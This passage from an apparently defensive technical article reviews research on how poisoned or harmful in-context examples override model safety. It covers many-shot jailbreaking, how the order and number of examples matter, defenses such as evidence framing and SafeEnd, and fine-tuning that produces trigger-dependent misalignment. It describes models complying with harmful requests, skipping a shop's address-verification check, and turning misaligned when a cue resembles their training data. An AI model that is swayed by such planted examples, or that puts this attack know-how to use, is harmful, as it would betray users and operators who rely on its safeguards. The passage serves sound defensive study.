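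That matters because some effects in other models were about this small. In a larger run, 10.9% of Grok 4.1's answers were misaligned after financial demonstrations and none after documents. Kimi K2.5 showed a gap of 6.2 points when the examples stated false beliefs, but no clear gap for finance. Several open Qwen and Mistral models showed no consistent gap, and mostly refused or became incoherent when given harmful examples. An operator who replaces one model with another therefore can't assume that the first model's result still holds.

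### The same search results under two framings

These experiments used hand-assembled prompts, so Liu and colleagues also ran one with a real retriever. They built a collection for each topic with equal numbers of harmful and safe documents, then retrieved eight documents for each of 24 questions about that topic. Gemini received the same eight documents twice, presented once as neutral evidence and once as behavior to follow.

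| Topic | Harmful share of retrieved documents | Unsafe answers, evidence framing | Unsafe answers, continuation framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 26% | 1.0% | 18.8% |
| Sports | 46% | 2.6% | 54.5% |

Under continuation framing, nearly one in five answers was unsafe, even though about three quarters of the retrieved finance documents were safe.

These unsafe answers were on the same topic as the documents. Evidence that retrieved documents affected unrelated questions was much weaker. On the full set of 64 questions, 7 of 154 coherent answers were misaligned under continuation framing of the finance documents, compared with none under evidence framing, and the difference was not statistically significant after correction. In a small sports check, 11 of 22 answers were misaligned, which suggests a larger effect but is based on very few answers. The on-topic result matters more for the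 shop, because a bad example about changing addresses does harm when a customer asks to change an address.

### A system message that marks text as evidence

An operator can also state the evidence framing in the system message, which models are trained to prioritize over the user's message. Liu and colleagues tested this on Gemini against two attacks that put harmful examples in the user's message. One attack told the model to continue the pattern, and the other claimed false authority for the examples. The researchers kept the user's message the same and only added or removed a system message saying that the block of examples was untrusted evidence.

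Without the system message, the attacks made between 40% and 56% of answers misaligned, depending on the attack and topic. With it, the judge found no misaligned answers in any of the four tests, each of which had 105 answers. A human rater who checked a sample also found no misalignment in the 12 answers given with the system message, but found 14 of the 16 given without it misaligned. Zero in 105 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.5%.

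The result shows that one model obeyed a fixed system message rather than two fixed attacks. Liu and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the message or work over several turns, and in *Hidden in Memory*, warnings were less effective when attackers adapted. The message also changed both the description of the text and the priority of the instruction, so the test can't separate their effects.

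In these tests, the instruction to imitate came from the attacker, so the system message could overrule it. But in a demonstration store like the shop's, the operator instructs the model to imitate the retrieved examples, and that instruction also covers any poisoned ones.

### What evidence framing may cost

If evidence framing stops a model from copying bad examples, it may also stop it from copying the good ones that the store exists to supply. Liu and colleagues did not measure this. They did ask the model to find a verification code that appeared only in the protected text, and it succeeded in all 64 attempts in every protected condition. This shows that the model could still find information in the text, but the shop needs to know whether its model would still copy good behavior, such as asking for confirmation after seeing an example in which the assistant did so.

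No study described here directly compares presenting examples as behavior to copy with presenting them as evidence, but three come close. The judge model in *AgentTrust* became more accurate when it used past cases as evidence, so good cases can help without serving as demonstrations. However, that model was assessing actions, not writing replies modeled on the cases.

*The Impact of Role Design in In-Context Learning for Large Language Models* (Rouzegar and Makrehchi, 2025) compared presenting three good examples as real conversation turns with presenting the same examples as text in the user's message. With GPT-4o, using turns raised the F1 score (a measure of accuracy, here out of 100) by 1 to 5 points on four language tasks. With Llama-2-13B, it raised the score by 10 to 26 points on three tasks and lowered it by 8 on the fourth. Both versions presented the examples as behavior to copy,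 so the results show the effect of using turns, not of presenting examples as evidence. The study also didn't measure safety.

Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, tested ten open models by moving the same block of five examples to different places in the prompt. On one task, moving them from the start of the user's message to the start of the system message changed more than 20% of the answers from a Llama model with 3 billion weights, but fewer than 10% from one with 70 billion. Placing the examples early generally gave the best accuracy, though the best position varied by task and model. An operator who moves examples to reframe them may therefore change the model's performance for reasons unrelated to the framing.

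The cost could be large enough to outweigh the protection. Suppose the shop's model asks for a code 98% of the time after good demonstrations, but only 90% of the time when it treats the same examples as evidence. Suppose also that a bad demonstration makes it skip the code half the time, while a bad document has no effect. If 1% of prompts contain a bad example, the model skips the code in

0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 50% = 2.5%

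of requests under continuation framing, and in 10% under evidence framing. With these invented numbers, evidence framing would be safer only if more than about one prompt in six contained a bad example.

An average over ordinary customers would understate the risk an attacker poses, because someone who has planted an example will send requests that retrieve it. For those requests, the model skips the code 50% of the time under continuation framing and 10% under evidence framing.

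The shop could present examples that staff have reviewed as demonstrations and unreviewed conversations as evidence. It could state the confirmation rule in the system message so that the rule doesn't depend on either. The instruction to follow the examples would have to apply only to the reviewed ones, since Gemini copied documents readily when told to. This approach would use provenance that a careful operator already records, but it needs testing.

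### Combining examples with instructions

Adding good examples to a written safety instruction can also backfire. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested two system messages in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*. The role prompt described the model as a safe, helpful and harmless assistant, and the task prompt described its task as giving helpful, accurate and safe responses. Both also told it to refuse harmful requests. The researchers combined each prompt with either three general examples, such as a question about the capital of France, or three examples of refusing a harmful request.

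They then sent the models 520 harmful instructions from the AdvBench benchmark, each disguised with six jailbreak methods, which are ways of wording a request to get around safety training. The table shows how many percentage points the examples added to the share of safe responses, compared with the same system message alone.

| Model | Role prompt, general examples | Role prompt, refusal examples | Task prompt, general examples | Task prompt, refusal examples |
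|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Embedded-7B | +4.3 | +3.9 | −1.9 | −3.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | +1.0 | −1.9 | +4.7 | −10.7 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | −0.4 | +2.2 | −9.7 | +0.1 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | +0.6 | +4.5 | −21.2 | −13.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Think | −5.0 | −13.2 | −4.9 | −15.9 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that examples strengthen role prompts and weaken task prompts. The abstract gives the largest gain as 4.5 points and the introduction gives 4.3. Both figures are in the table, but the first comes from refusal examples and the second from general ones. The largest loss, 21.2 points, also came from general examples. The largest loss from refusal examples was 15.9 points.

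The evidence that examples help role prompts is weak. The paper reports average gains of 2.0 points from general examples and 2.2 from refusal examples, but these averages exclude Qwen3-8B-Think, which reasons before it answers. The average gain from general examples across the other four models is 1.4, not 2.0. With all five models included, the average change is +0.1 points for general examples and −0.9 for refusal examples. Across the paper's four benchmarks, examples slightly lowered the safety of role prompts, by an average of 0.6 points for general examples and 0.9 for refusal examples.

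The harm to task prompts is better supported. On AdvBench, the average change across all five models was −6.6 points with general examples and −8.7 with refusal examples. Both averages remain near −7 without the reasoning model. But general examples improved Qwen3-8B's result, and the study used only one wording of each prompt. The difference between role and task prompts may therefore come from that wording rather than from assigning a role or stating a task.

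Wang and colleagues offer theorems to explain the pattern. The first treats the model as inferring a way of behaving, θ, from the examples it sees:

P(θ | examples) ∝ P(θ) × P(y₁ | x₁, θ) × … × P(yₖ | xₖ, θ)

Here xᵢ is the request in an example and yᵢ is the reply. A safe model is more likely than an unsafe one to refuse a harmful request, so each refusal makes safe behavior more probable. But this argument doesn't depend on a role prompt, so the gain should be the same with a task prompt. It also doesn't explain why general examples would help, since safe and unsafe models would both name the capital of France.

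The second argument is that examples draw the model's attention away from the instruction. If the instruction has length L₀ and the examples have length L_F, the instruction's share of attention shrinks roughly in line with

L₀ / (L₀ + L_F)

This applies to a role prompt as much as to a task prompt. According to the paper, a role prompt benefits from coming first, but the paper's formula puts both kinds of prompt before the examples. The theorems therefore assume the difference between the prompts rather than explain it. The paper also says that refusal examples do more harm because they are longer, but Qwen-7B-Chat and Llama-2-7B-Chat both lost more with general examples. Its limitations section calls the mechanisms hypotheses, which is fairer than "validated".

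Operators can use the table without the theory. They should measure the safety of their deployed model with their instruction alone, with their examples alone and with both. This check is more urgent if the model reasons before answering, because Qwen3-8B-Think became less safe in all four combinations.

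## How many examples it takes to override safety training

Those tests used only three examples, yet they changed the share of safe responses by as much as 21 points. Hundreds of examples can do far more. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues filled prompts with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, then added a request the model would normally refuse. Five examples had no effect on Anthropic's Claude 2.0, but 256 worked consistently. On yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy, about 128 examples were enough to make all five models tested, including GPT-4, give the harmful answers.

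A retriever usually returns far fewer examples than that. Whether the smaller number protects a store depends on how quickly examples weaken a model's safety training and how well newer training resists them.

### Starting point and slope

When attacks almost never succeed, counting successes reveals little. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the probability that the model assigned to a harmful response, and averaged its negative logarithm, L, over many requests. L is 0 when the model is certain to give that response, and it grows as the response becomes less likely. With n examples in the prompt, L followed a power law:

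L(n) = C / nᵅ + K

C sets the starting level, α sets how fast L falls as the number of examples grows, and K is a floor. If K is 0, the curve is a straight line on a log-log plot, where C determines the intercept and α the slope.

Suppose K is 0, α is 0.5, and a model complies once L falls to a tenth of C's original value. An attacker then needs 100 examples. Training that doubles C raises the number to 400, which an attacker can still reach with a long enough prompt. Training that halves α instead raises it to 10,000. If α is 0, extra examples don't help the attacker.

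Standard safety training mainly raised C and did not reduce α. Anil and colleagues then trained models to respond harmlessly to this specific attack, using prompts with up to ten bad examples, and tested the supervised version on prompts with up to 30. Again C rose and α barely changed. Anthropic wrote in its summary for general readers, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), that such training "merely delayed the jailbreak".

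Harmless tasks, including question answering and reasoning, also followed power laws. The same ability therefore probably lets a model learn from examples both to follow the shop's rules and to break them, and Anil and colleagues warn that suppressing only the harmful use may be difficult. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family learned faster from examples, so it took fewer harmful ones to override their safety training.

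The subject of the examples also mattered. Examples about discrimination alone did not make Claude 2.0 comply with requests involving deception, but a mixture of other subjects did. Bad entries on many topics in a retrieval store may therefore weaken a model's refusals more broadly than the same number on one topic. But examples on one topic can also have wider effects, since Liu and colleagues saw eight bad financial answers change how Gemini responded to unrelated questions.

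### Safety training as odds

Bayesian updating, a rule for revising odds as evidence arrives, gives a simpler picture of the starting point and the slope. Treat each bad example as evidence that the prompt shows an unsafe assistant. If an unsafe assistant is r times as likely as a safe one to respond that way, the odds on safe behavior after n bad examples are

starting odds / rⁿ

Suppose the odds start at 10,000 to 1 in favor of safe behavior, and each bad example halves those odds. After 13 examples, the odds still slightly favor safe behavior, but after the 14th they favor unsafe behavior. The table shows how many examples it takes with other values.

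| Starting odds on safe behavior | Each example doubles the odds against it (r = 2) | Each example raises them by a tenth (r = 1.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 1 | 14 | 97 |
| 100 million to 1 | 27 | 194 |

An attacker has to add only 13 examples if the starting odds are made 10,000 times better, but 83 if each example is made less persuasive.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Scaling Laws for In-Context Learning*, fitted Bayesian curves to the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and the version trained to follow instructions. Instruction training lowered the starting probability of unsafe behavior, but with enough examples the estimated probability still rose to its maximum.

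In experiments on toy models, Arora and colleagues found more reason for hope about training. Small amounts of supervised training mostly changed the odds of each behavior before the model saw any examples, but preference training on very little data suppressed unwanted behavior so thoroughly that examples could not bring it back. Too much preference training also damaged the wanted behavior. Arora and colleagues add that a good fit doesn't prove that models are Bayesian. On seven real models, their curves fit only about as well as the alternatives.

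A constant r is also too simple, because it would not produce a power law. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) uses a formula in which the evidence need not add up at a constant rate. Without the term for direct changes to the model's internal state, it amounts to

log odds on the new behavior = b + γNᵖ

Here N is the number of examples, b reflects the starting odds, and γ is the strength of the evidence. If p is less than 1, each further example counts for less. If p is 0.5 and the first example still doubles the odds, overcoming odds of 10,000 to 1 takes 177 examples instead of 14, and overcoming 100 million to 1 takes 707 instead of 27. Better starting odds protect much more under this formula, which is closer to what Anil and colleagues found.

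Good examples may not cancel out an equal number of bad ones, because a harmful answer can shift the odds on safe behavior more than a refusal does. Suppose a safe assistant refuses 99% of harmful requests and an unsafe one refuses half of them. A refusal in the prompt then improves the odds by a factor of about 2 (0.99 / 0.50), but a harmful answer worsens them by a factor of 50 (0.50 / 0.01), so it would take six refusals to make up for one harmful answer.

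Anil and colleagues found that refusals placed before 205 bad examples lowered the attack success rate only from 61% to 54%. Written warnings before and after the same prompt lowered it to 2%, though the team did not measure how the warnings affected the model's usefulness.

### Training that flattened the slope

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) had more success with targeted training in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 prompts. Some contained long runs of bad examples followed by a good response, and others were ordinary conversations or number puzzles, included to preserve the model's normal abilities.

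They also tested a simple software defense that removed the special markers labeling user and assistant turns from the user's message. An attacker could then only imitate the markers with ordinary text, and the training data included such imitations too.

The table shows the share of responses that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged appropriate after the longest attack, which used 28 examples for the third set of harmful questions and 48 for the rest.

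| Type of attack | Original model | Markers removed | Fine-tuned | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, set 1 | 56% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Harmful questions, set 2 | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful questions, set 3 | 79% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Insulting the user | 4% | 27% | 100% | 99% |

A second judge, GPT-4 Turbo, mostly agreed, but it rated 46% of the responses appropriate, compared with 27% for Sonnet. Sets 2 and 3 were not in the training data, so the protection carried over to new questions.

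Fine-tuning eliminated the downward trend on three of the four sets and reduced it to a slight slope on set 1. Ackerman and Panickssery projected that the attack would start to work at about 256 examples, roughly four times as much text as they could fit in this model's prompt.

Ackerman and Panickssery attribute their better results to the imitation markers in their training data. Prompt length may be another reason. Anil and colleagues tested on prompts up to three times as long as those they had trained on, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 harmful answers or 65 insults and never tested more than 48. Their result shows that training can flatten the slope over the lengths it covers, at least on one small model, but not that the slope stays flat for hundreds of examples.

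Removing the markers might also help less with a larger model. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that removing them worked partly because an 8B model has trouble recognizing imitations. When Anil and colleagues replaced the usual labels with different ones, the attack seemed to work slightly better.

The fine-tuned model could still learn a new rule from harmless examples, an ability that a demonstration store depends on, and it refused fewer harmless requests than before. The main drawback was in long, ordinary conversations, where both judges preferred the original model's replies. On one set of real user conversations, Sonnet preferred the original 53% of the time and the fine-tuned model 22%.

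### Mixtures of good and bad examples

A partly poisoned store would often return good and bad examples together. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, studied such mixtures in four models. In the main tests, they gave each model up to 128 past turns, some with helpful answers to harmless requests and some with answers to harmful ones. They tested 1,404 new harmful requests, each with two random selections of examples.

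Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B generally complied more as the harmful share of the examples rose, even though the total number of examples stayed the same. If these models had learned only that the assistant does whatever it is asked, the harmful share would not have mattered. GPT-OSS-20B rarely complied, whatever the share.

To separate the two kinds of example, Dai and Patel fitted this formula to results with 8, 16 or 32 harmful examples and varying numbers of harmless ones:

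log odds of complying = β₀ + β₁ log(H + 1) + β₂ log(B + 1)

H is the number of harmful examples and B is the number of harmless, or benign, ones. A negative β₂ means harmless examples make the model safer. The last column below shows the formula's result for 32 harmless examples.

| Model | β₂ | Change in the odds of complying with a harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.201 | Down 50% |
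| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.178 | Down 46% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | −0.012 | No clear effect |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.032 | Up 12%, from a low level |

The harmless examples were everyday requests, mostly unrelated to safety. Dai and Patel suggest that these examples reinforced the role of a helpful and harmless assistant in Gemma and Llama. Zhao and colleagues found the opposite in agents. All seven carried out more harmful tasks after retrieving records of harmless ones. Records of completed work may encourage a model to finish the job in a way that chat answers don't. An operator therefore can't rely on harmless entries to offset harmful ones.

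The effect also depended on the stage of training. OLMo's developers released versions from several stages, so Dai and Patel could test each one. After supervised training alone, 32 harmless examples raised the odds of complying with a harmful request by about 38%. After direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, the effect disappeared. Dai and Patel call this the "critical training stage" in their abstract, but the evidence comes from a single model family, and some other form of further training might also have removed the effect.

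The order of the examples made a large difference in the three susceptible models. With 32 examples of each kind, Gemma complied 35 percentage points more often when the harmful ones came last than when they came first. The difference was about 19 points for Llama and 13 for OLMo. Putting the harmful examples in the middle had nearly the same result as putting them first, so compliance depended on whether any of them were close to the new request.

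The effect of example order varies between tests. In Qiu and colleagues' classification tests, the same Llama model did worst when the misleading examples came first. An order that gives the best accuracy may therefore not be the safest.

A model can also copy the form of its examples without copying the behavior they show. When every example began with "Answer:", Llama used that opening in 87% of its refusals. Gemma almost never copied the examples' openings when it refused. If the shop's model adopts the store's greeting and layout, that is weak evidence that it has also learned to ask for a code.

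GPT-OSS-20B resisted the harmful examples in every order, so even a fairly small open model can withstand them. Dai and Patel suspect that its safety training covered such attacks, but they couldn't check. They also counted any response that wasn't a refusal as compliance, so some of the compliant responses from all four models may have been useless to an attacker.

### One refusal at the end

If the latest example has the most influence, a single good one placed last might outweigh many bad ones. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a defense of this kind, called SafeEnd, in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*. After the user's request, SafeEnd adds one fixed exchange in which an assistant refuses to help bypass security checks. They report that this cut the average attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B from 76.7% to 2.8%, although the eight results in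 their table average 2.3%.

Half of those eight results come from attacks that escalate over a conversation, not from stacked examples. For the basic many-shot attack on HarmBench, position made nearly all the difference:

| Position of the refusal | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No refusal added | 63.5% |
| Before the bad examples | 58.0% |
| Among the bad examples | 42.5% |
| After the user's request | 4.2% |

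The paper is inconsistent about how many bad examples these attacks contained. Its main table gives success rates of 63.5% for Llama and 39.5% for Qwen2.5-7B with 32 examples. But according to the text accompanying a figure, Llama reached 63.5% at 64 examples, and Qwen rose from 22.0% to 39.5% between 32 and 256. The table may therefore show each model's worst result, not its result at 32. The defense looks strong either way, since it kept the success rate at about 4% or less for all four models in the figure.

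### Do examples act like training?

Chen and colleagues explain both the attack and the defense as implicit fine-tuning, meaning that examples in the prompt change the model's internal state much as training on them would. In both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, they found that the internal representation of a harmful request moved steadily toward the region where harmless requests usually sit as the number of bad examples rose from 1 to 16. This shift fits their explanation, but the Bayesian account could also explain it.

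The mathematical argument is weaker than the paper suggests. It defines the model's internal state after reading N bad examples as

Z*(x) = Z(x; θ − (η/N)(g₁ + … + g_N))

Here Z is the internal state for request x, θ is the model's weights, and η is the training step size. Each g is a gradient, which gives the direction in which training on one example would move the weights. The paper shows that, if η is small, the change in Z is roughly proportional to the average gradient.

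That derivation assumes that examples act like a training step, so it can't prove that they do. The paper also cites work showing that the effect of a prompt can be written as a change to some of the model's weights, but this need not be the change that fine-tuning would make. The formula also averages the gradients by dividing by N, so with a fixed η, adding more examples of the same kind would not increase the shift, although the theory is meant to explain why more examples make the attack stronger.

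Llama and Qwen process text from left to right, so a refusal added after a harmful request can't change how they have already represented the request. It can only influence what the model does next. This is another problem with Chen and colleagues' explanation that the defense works by pulling the representation of the request back toward safety. The simple Bayesian formula can't explain the result either, because it gives the same answer whatever the order of the examples.

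### Whether the model still answers the request

When a complete exchange comes after the user's request, it is unclear which request the model is responding to, because the last thing it reads is a different request that already has an answer. If it continues that exchange or refuses the wrong request, its output will contain nothing harmful, and the judge will record a successful defense.

The tests on harmless requests count against the idea that the added exchange regularly distracts the model. With SafeEnd, Llama's score on grade-school mathematics fell only from 78.1 to 77.8, and the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that it refused rose only from 9.0% to 9.2%. But these tests don't show what happens after a long run of harmful examples. To find out, a reader would have to check whether the responses in the attack tests refused the user's request.

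Chen and colleagues did not test the most natural position in a demonstration store, after all the other examples and just before the new request. The shop could put its example about confirming an address there without interrupting the conversation. Dai and Patel's results on order make this position promising, but they come from moving harmful examples, not refusals. Chen and colleagues also did not test attackers who knew about SafeEnd and adapted to it.

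### How newer models hold up

Most of these results come from small or older models, and newer models resist plain harmful examples much better. In Chen and colleagues' tests on HarmBench, the basic many-shot attack succeeded about 10% of the time against GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro with no added defense. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that harmful examples in ordinary question-and-answer form never succeeded against GPT-5.4, but that the same content presented differently succeeded 58% of the time.

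OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, resists jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol did, even over long interactions. In OpenAI's tests on a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol.

The system card's jailbreak tests use both a fixed set of adversarial prompts and attackers that adapt over several turns. They measure the model without the extra safeguards OpenAI uses in production. The fixed prompts were designed to beat earlier models, which exaggerates the improvement, but half of them came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training. Neither test measures how refusals change as the number of examples grows, so they don't show whether adding examples no longer weakens refusals or the model just refuses more often to begin with.

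Long conversations remain a weakness in some recent models. Cisco found that attacks spread over several turns succeeded 24.7% of the time against GPT-5.4, compared with 2.7% for single messages. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 11.2% and 2.2%. The attackers adapted to the model's replies, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of added examples alone.

### Counting the examples in a store

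With k = 3 or k = 8, retrieved examples are unlikely to override a model's refusal to help with something seriously dangerous. In Ackerman and Panickssery's tests of the original Llama model, Sonnet judged 3% to 6% of responses to harmful questions inappropriate after four bad examples, compared with 1% to 5% after none. Limiting the number of retrieved examples is therefore a protection against this, and the shop loses little by it.

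Milder misconduct takes far fewer examples. After four examples of insulting the user, Sonnet classified 42% of the same model's responses as inappropriate, up from 2% with no examples. The shop's own rules may be just as easy to override, because no developer trained the model to ask for a code before changing an address. Suppose the odds that it asks are 4 to 1, and each bad example halves them. Two bad examples would make the odds even. A single retrieval with k = 3 could return three, which would make the model twice as likely to skip the code as to ask for it.

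An agent's prompt can also contain many examples without anyone noticing, because one stored record may show many actions. If an agent retrieves three complete runs of 40 steps each, its prompt contains 120 examples of how to act. These probably have less effect than 120 independent examples, since a run that breaks a rule once may keep breaking it for the same reason. But an operator who sees only that the agent retrieves three records (k = 3) would underestimate the risk. Retrieving just the relevant steps, or a short summary, would reduce that risk.

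The agent's current session adds to the number of examples in the prompt, even if the example store is clean. Suppose the shop's agent has approved 60 refunds without a photograph since the morning, and the policy changes at noon. Suspending the old examples in the store leaves those 60 approvals in the prompt, with the most recent ones next to the next customer's request. The shop should start a new session when the policy changes, or at least remove the old approvals and state the new rule after any remaining history.

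## Whether to fine-tune instead

No developer has trained the shop's model to ask for a code, but the shop could do this itself by fine-tuning an open model or paying a provider to fine-tune a rented one. The model should then ask for the code even when the retriever finds nothing useful. But training can go wrong, and the damage is harder to find and undo than a bad entry in a store of examples.

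### Teaching untrained models with examples

Early comparisons used base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) compared base models prompted with three examples and a set of rules with the developers' fine-tuned versions of those models. They used the benchmark MT-Bench, in which a model answers a question and then a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores each answer from 1 to 10.

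| Model | First answer, examples only | First answer, fine-tuned | Follow-up, examples only | Follow-up, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

With three examples, these base models scored within 1.4 points of the fine-tuned versions on first answers, but GPT-4's base model scored four points lower on follow-ups.

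The developers had used far more data, so Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned two of the models on only as many examples as they put in the prompt. With Mistral, fine-tuning and prompting did equally well on first answers with up to 50 examples. Beyond that, only fine-tuning kept improving the score. With Llama-3.1-8B, prompting worked better with 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed at least 2,000 examples to match prompting's best result.

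Fine-tuning consistently did better on follow-ups, where adding more examples to the prompt made the models worse. Those examples all ended after one answer, and the models seem to have copied that style. Extending the original three examples to two turns raised Llama's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44, so part of the gap came from the choice of examples.

Most operators now start with a model that already follows instructions, and this study didn't test safety. Its most useful finding for them is that models fine-tuned on one-turn conversations could still handle a second turn, while models prompted with such conversations got worse at it.

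### Retrieved examples against fine-tuning

*Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026) is a more relevant comparison. It found that leading models give nearly everyone the same warm support, even people who have behaved badly and need to be told so. A judge model classified 99.8% of GPT-5.1's replies as supportive in this sense, compared with 49% of the top-rated human replies to the same posts. The researchers then tried to correct this in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model.

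Two judge models, Gemma and Qwen, scored the replies to 1,652 test situations on these measures:

- *Reference fit* is the share of replies that take the same broad approach as the top-rated human reply, such as supporting, challenging or giving neutral instructions. Only constructive approaches count as a match.
- *Warranted pushback* is how often the model challenges the person in the 642 situations where Gemma thought a challenge was needed. *Unwarranted pushback* is how often it does so in the 605 where Gemma thought it was not.
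- *Truth and accountability* is a rating from 1 to 7 of how honest the reply is about risks and responsibilities. The results show the change from the original model.

The comparison tested fine-tuning against prompts that each included three examples from a pool of 4,219. Randomly chosen examples raised the truth and accountability score by 0.20 points in Gemma's ratings and 0.16 in Qwen's. Retrieved examples raised it by 0.40 and 0.30, and fine-tuning by 0.42 and 0.35. Reference fit rose from 24% for the original model to about 30% with retrieved examples and 33% after fine-tuning.

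Retrieval achieved about two thirds of fine-tuning's improvement in fit and about nine tenths of its improvement in truth and accountability. The two methods did not use identical data, since the fine-tuned model was trained on 1,825 selected replies. With retrieval, the model also pushed back less when pushback was warranted than it did with fine-tuning, which matters because the main purpose was to get the model to challenge people.

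The choice of training data and method made a much larger difference, as these averages over the two judges show:

| Version of the model | Reference fit | Warranted pushback | Unwarranted pushback | Truth and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23.6% | 13.5% | 2.0% | 0 |
| Told to plan its approach first | 35.3% | 13.2% | 2.1% | +0.03 |
| Fine-tuned on human replies | 12.5% | 52.6% | 11.7% | −1.10 |
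| Fine-tuned on selected model-written replies | 32.6% | 39.5% | 4.5% | +0.40 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 40.7% | 51.0% | 6.4% | +0.98 |

Telling the model to plan first gave better reference fit than ordinary fine-tuning but did not make the model challenge people more often. Many situations call for support, so a model can score well on fit while rarely challenging anyone. The small gap in fit between retrieval and fine-tuning may therefore understate how much the two methods differ.

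Training directly on human replies made the model blunt and less truthful. Its score on grade-school mathematics also fell from 91% to about 73%. In a separate study, 199 experienced advice-givers rated models on seven-point scales for tone, understanding and accountability. They rated three models trained on human replies about 1.4 to 1.8 points lower than the original.

The better recipe used human replies only as a guide. The model wrote several replies to each situation, a judge picked the one closest in approach to the human reply, and the model was trained on that one. This kept its mathematics score within two points of the original. Reinforcement learning, with Gemma's quality ratings as the reward, then produced the best results in the table. Gemma was also one of the judges, but Qwen's ratings showed nearly the same gains.

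Fine-tuning can steer a model more strongly than three retrieved examples, but only with a good training recipe. Examples that an operator's staff wrote for the retrieval store may not make good training data.

### Requests that nobody foresaw

A store of examples helps most when it holds one relevant to the request. Fine-tuning affects every response, so in principle it could also help with problems that nobody has written an example for. Anthropic's findings on whether it does are mixed.

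In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehavior in a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma. Training on stories of AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

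Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character had often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts.

These findings are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues also saw training fail to carry over. Training on cases like those in the test improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits. An operator would probably start with this kind of training, collecting past failures and fine-tuning on corrected versions. The broader training worked better, but it requires varied material about why an action is right, and the evidence for it comes from a developer training its own models.

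Kumar and colleagues ran a smaller test of coverage. They left 285 examples on five subjects, including marriage and the workplace, out of one model's training data, and compared it with a control model trained without 285 examples on other subjects. The two models showed no clear difference in fit on 418 situations about the five subjects. But the control had improved little on the original model in these situations, so there was not much benefit to lose.

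A store of examples can also help with unfamiliar requests. Meade and colleagues' retrieved examples improved the tone of replies to remarks from a different dataset, but a specific rule still needs its own example.

### When narrow training spreads

Fine-tuning can also generalize in harmful ways. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

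Common remedies can hide this problem without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) first diluted the insecure code with harmless conversations. The resulting models passed the usual test. Even when 90% of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%.

They then asked the same questions with a system message telling the model to format its answer as a Python string, which made the prompt resemble the coding tasks from training. Although only 20% of the training data was insecure code, 22% of GPT-4o's answers and 31% of GPT-4.1's were now misaligned. The subject of the user's message can also be the cue. After training on recipes, 20% of them for poisonous fish dishes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were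 misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Training on harmless conversations after training on insecure code worked much better. After 10,000 of these conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to prompts with the coding cue only 0.41% of the time, though the original model gave none.

A third remedy, called inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to the training prompts that makes the bad behavior expected. This is meant to make the model treat the behavior as following orders and not as part of its character. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction to answer such questions incorrectly. When they repeated the instruction in later tests on other subjects, 22% of the model's answers were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, and 12% if GPT-4.1 had written them.

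A fine-tuned model can therefore behave like a store with a poisoned entry, going wrong only when a request resembles the bad example. The shop can search its store for the entry, but to find the problem in a trained model, it would have to guess the cue that triggers it. Bad examples in a prompt can also affect unrelated answers, as Liu and colleagues found with Gemini, but the effect lasts only while the examples remain there.

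### Poisoned training data

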